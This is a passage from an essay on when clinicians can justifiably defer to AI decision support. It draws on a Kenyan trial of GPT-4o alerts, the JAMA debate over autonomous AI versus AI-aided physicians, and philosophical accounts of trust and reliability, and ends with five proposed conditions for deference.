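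The officers also left much of the advice unused. The expert panel judged the advice in 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if those 232 included all the neutral and unsafe advice, officers rejected at least 150 recommendations the panel approved. The condition above would allow an officer who caught 60 percent of the 42 bad recommendations to reject about 25 of the 918 good ones.

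The panel judged the officers' response justified in only 28 percent of cases. That figure may be too low, because officers may not have recorded their good reasons for ignoring an alert. Some alerts also concerned gaps such as missing vital signs, which are less serious than prescribing the wrong drug. But the figures suggest that rejecting good advice was the more common mistake in these clinics.

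In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits with an unresolved red alert than clinicians who could not. Penda then coached its staff and sent each clinician their own rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among colleagues, and the rate fell substantially. Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives in their trial, which may be one reason for its modest results. However, such rankings also count justified deviations against the clinician.

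Neither study had a group of officers who had to follow the advice, so neither shows whether patients would have done better if officers had deferred to it. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might make fewer wrong recommendations for officers to catch.

### Whether AI alone would do better

If a system becomes accurate enough, almost no clinician will override it selectively enough to improve on its decisions. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and oncologist, and Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made a version of this argument in *JAMA* in August 2026. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines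 and managing chronic disease. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes their forecast that such systems will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

Their general evidence comes from two reviews described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). One, from 2024, combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that working together improved results where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own. The other covered 52 clinical studies and found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, probably describing the same review, reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. In Everett and colleagues'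 trial, GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than the physicians who used it. AI therefore tends to help clinicians, but they often fail to improve the results of a system that is already better than they are.

In direct comparisons, some of which the essay cites, AI outperforms physicians by a wide margin. The figures below come from Medical Economics, Hindustan Times and, for o1-preview, epocrates.

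| System and cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, 159 consultations with simulated patients | Questioning about the complaint rated favourably in 97% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases | Correct diagnosis listed first in 60% | 15.9% (on 302 of the cases) |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system, 56 difficult cases | Right about four times as often as physicians | No access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet |
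| MIRA, 311 cases with simulated health records | 87.8% correct | 78.1% correct |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, 76 emergency patients on arrival | Correct or nearly correct in 67.1% | 50.0–55.3% |

The last row is from a study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science* (April 2026), which used real, untidy patient records from a Boston hospital. The model was right for 9 to 13 more patients than the physicians were. Reviewers did not know whether an answer came from a physician or the model. This is stronger evidence than an exam question, but the model and the physicians worked only from text. In Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says the models are good at combining information that a physician has gathered but poor at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient. According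 to Digital Health Insights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026), Brodeur said the team was "in no way" advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians.

In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer the complaint about artificial cases by citing a study by Zeltzer of 461 real online visits. An AI system questioned each patient and recommended treatment, and reviewers rated its recommendations above the physicians'. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations, but that does not mean they read them, as Arts and colleagues' study of GPs showed. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study because it covered simple complaints, the reviewers were not blinded, and the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21 percent of cases. Because the AI left about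 a fifth of these simple cases to the physician, the study supports dividing the work more strongly than it supports removing the physician.

The two sides also disagree about whether patients can tell an AI what it needs to know. Robert Wachter, head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already selected the facts. But he points to the experiment in which 1,298 members of the public did badly with LLMs that could solve the same cases alone. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that those participants were describing someone else's illness, and that a person with the worst headache of their life would say so. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to AMIE's results, because the patients who talked to AMIE were actors.

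One of the essay's five tasks is prescribing treatment that agrees with guidelines. A system that recommends an anticoagulant to every eligible patient, including the man with four falls, would score perfectly on that task. A high score therefore cannot show that AI alone is better for patients whom the guideline does not fit. According to Medical Economics, the essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, some of them on cases with atypical features. An override is most likely to help in such atypical cases.

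Two of the four writers stand to gain if people accept the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI and reserves physicians for prescriptions and complicated cases. Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the literature review, though it does not refute the evidence.

Sumant Ranji, a physician, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that many of the studies favouring AI measure steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline. Hospitals have learned over decades that improving these steps does not always improve patients' health. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial as a recent example, but that trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it does not show how AI alone would perform. Ranji's standard also applies to keeping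 a physician in charge of a highly accurate system, since no trial measuring patient outcomes has shown that this is safer than letting the system act alone.

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the prediction. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, but that preference does not show which care is better. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his stronger objections, that many of the studies were simulations without blinding and that not all of them support the essay's conclusion. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast covers the next four years. The AMA represents physicians, who have their own stake in the outcome.

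### Reliance, belief and warranted trust

None of these studies addresses what would justify a doctor in adopting a recommendation she has not worked through herself. Philosophers have proposed different answers, and a guideline-following system is a good test case for them.

Joshua Hatherley argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. On this view, trust is an attitude towards someone who can have good or bad intentions and can betray that trust. Hatherley worries that if patients have to rely on AI for medical decisions, trust between patients and clinicians will suffer.

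The anticoagulant program fits Hatherley's description. It cannot betray the man with four falls, because it has no attitude towards him. But its advice depends on people: a panel weighed the evidence, a programmer turned the recommendation into a rule and a hospital installed it. A doctor might reasonably follow the program because they trust the panel, but only if the programmer and the hospital also did their jobs properly, which the programmer who used an outdated list of vascular diseases did not. Hatherley's distinction helps identify who has let the patient down when something goes wrong, but it gives a doctor little help in deciding whether to follow a particular recommendation, since it implies that nobody can trust even the best systems.

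In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output because the process behind it is usually right, even if nobody can follow how it works. Evidence of reliability includes technical checks of the software, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, the system's record in earlier use and the expert knowledge that went into it. Doctors already prescribe many drugs this way, relying on trial results when the mechanism is uncertain.

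The difficulty is deciding which process has to be reliable, which epistemologists call the generality problem. In the invented example, the system is right for 88.5 percent of all patients, 95 percent of those who fit the guideline and 30 percent of those who do not. The same software produces the recommendations for exceptional patients and for everyone else, so the 88.5 percent figure seems to support them all. The practical answer for a doctor is to use the figure for the narrowest tested group that she can identify. She may be justified in believing the recommendation until the man mentions his falls, after which the program's record with robust patients no longer supports it.

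Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in the system's output is necessary but not enough to justify acting on it, because someone still has to deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. A reliable estimate of survival, for example, is not enough to choose a treatment for a cancer patient who would accept a shorter life with fewer side effects.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, calls trust warranted if it results from the system's actual trustworthiness. One way to test this is to make the system worse and see whether people trust it less. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments followed labels that were meaningless, so by this test they had little warrant for following them. A doctor passes the test if she relies on a program because a colleague checked a year of its advice and would have noticed a decline,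 but not if she relies on it because the screen looks professional.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust always concerns a particular expectation, which they call a contract. A doctor can expect the anticoagulant program to apply the guideline correctly, or to recommend what is best for the patient in front of her. The program may meet the first expectation every time and fail the second for every frail patient. Evidence that it applies the guideline correctly warrants trust only in the first, but a doctor who defers to it about treatment is relying on the second.

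### The conditions for deference

Taken together, the arithmetic, the trials and the philosophical arguments point to five conditions under which a clinician can reasonably adopt a recommendation in place of her own judgement:

- Researchers or the hospital have tested the system on patients like this one, and compared its advice with outcomes or careful case reviews as well as with the guideline.
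- The clinician knows the system's limits, including which facts it uses and which patients the guideline's trials left out.
- She has the means to notice an exception, which requires time with the patient and a screen that lists the facts behind the advice.
- She can override the advice without seeking permission or facing a penalty for a reasoned departure.
- An identifiable person or organisation answers for harm that the advice causes and has the power to correct the system.

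For a robust 70-year-old with atrial fibrillation, a well-tested anticoagulant program could meet all five conditions, and a doctor who recalculates the stroke score is probably wasting time. For the man with four falls, the program fails the first condition if nobody tested it on frail patients, but his doctor can recognise the exception if she knows that the program ignores frailty and asks him about falls.

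An LLM meets the first condition less easily, because its errors follow less clear patterns and a new version may behave differently. The second condition is also harder to meet, since no list of rules shows what the model will miss. The AMA has adopted a policy calling for standards that would help with both. They would cover how decision support cites its evidence, how developers validate it and how well physicians can understand it. Until such standards exist, deferring to an LLM is easiest to justify on narrow questions for which a hospital has tested the version it uses.

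Clinicians who can override the system will sometimes reject good advice, as the Kenyan officers apparently did. But even an accurate system's remaining errors may fall mainly on unusual patients, and removing the override would leave those patients with no protection. Asking clinicians for a short reason seems a better way to discourage careless overrides. The override also protects patients less if clinicians lose the skill to use it.

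The last condition depends mostly on institutions. epocrates notes that US liability law and regulation assume a human supervisor and that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. The clinician is therefore responsible by default, even for a faulty rule she could not see or change. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for failing to notice the falls, and the developer or hospital responsible for a program that misreads an amlodipine prescription.

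Sometimes a clinician has to decide when some conditions are not met. An unconscious patient cannot report earlier falls, and a clinical officer working alone at night may know less about a disease than the software does. Deferring can still be the best choice if the system is more likely to be right than the clinician. A specialist who treats that disease every day has less reason to defer to the same recommendation. Whether deference is justified therefore depends on the clinician as well as the system, so a single hospital rule for all staff will be wrong for some of them.

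Deferring to a system can be justified within narrow limits, as with insulin dosing. In a 2023 trial that Medical Economics describes, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin dosing instructions. According to Hindustan Times, a clinician sets the target and the limits, and the software can withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. Blood sugar readings reveal a wrong dose within days, whereas a patient on an anticoagulant may learn that the advice was wrong only after a stroke or a serious bleed.
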